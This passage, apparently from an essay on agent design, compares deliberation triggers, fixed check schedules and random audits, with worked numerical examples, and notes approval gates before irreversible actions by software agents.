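Checking every 25 decisions is about the best possible schedule here, and it beats any trigger that misses more than 12% of changes. If the trigger also gave false alarms on 2% of familiar decisions, the schedule would beat it if it missed more than 9% of changes. Deliberating on every decision is worse than using a trigger that never fires.

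The schedule does well because one check reveals a change that affects many later decisions. If the change lasted for only 20 decisions, missing it would lose just 10, and no schedule would be worth having. The same is true if shifted cases make up a tenth of decisions but occur individually at random, because finding one doesn't help predict the next.

As in the Tileworld, the best interval also depends on how often the world changes. With 100 familiar decisions between changes instead of 1,000, the best interval would be about 8.

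### Combining a trigger with a schedule

An agent can use a trigger and still set a maximum interval between deliberations. In the example, a trigger that misses 30% of changes loses 30 when used alone, and the best schedule alone loses 12. Adding a check every 50 decisions to the trigger reduces the loss to about 6.7. The checks limit the loss from changes the trigger misses, and they can be less frequent than in a schedule alone because the trigger detects most changes immediately.

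Checking at fixed intervals, however short, can't reliably prevent a mistake that can't be undone, because the mistake may happen between checks. The deliberation has to come right before the risky action. The surgical checklist requires a pause just before the first cut, and a software agent's operators could similarly require approval before it deletes a database or sends money. If the agent judges which actions are irreversible, it may fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind. A separate program can instead hold back every action that isn't on a list of safe ones. This will stop many harmless actions, but it can also stop a dangerous action of a kind that nobody has seen before.

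Compulsory deliberation also makes sense when people know a domain is new. The British visitor could check at every kerb for the first two weeks in France, because crossing a border is an obvious sign that the rules may be different. Many changes come without such a sign, so nobody knows when to start the extra checks.

Of these combinations, only the one with random checks can measure how many wrong defaults the trigger misses. The agent deliberates on a small random sample of the decisions where the trigger did not fire and counts how often the default was wrong. SOFAI's occasional random use of its slow solver could provide this measurement.

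Suppose that over 10,000 decisions the trigger fires 1,000 times and catches 600 errors. The agent also checks a random 90 of the 9,000 decisions where it didn't fire and finds that the default was wrong in nine of them. This suggests about 900 undetected errors, so the trigger is missing roughly 60% of all errors. Ninety checks give only a rough estimate, and the true number of undetected errors could plausibly be anywhere from 500 to 1,600. Even 500 would mean that the trigger misses nearly half of all errors.

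These checks would also let an agent learn about opportunities it never considered, a problem that Bratman and colleagues left open. If the estimated miss rate rises, the agent can lower the threshold for deliberation or shorten the maximum interval.

Detecting rare errors takes far more checks. If the default were wrong in only one silent decision in 1,000, a sample of 90 would contain no errors about 91% of the time, which matters if a single error could be disastrous. The estimate also counts only errors that deliberation can detect. When the slow process has the same wrong goal or false information as the default, it will reach the same decision on every check, and the measured miss rate will be zero.
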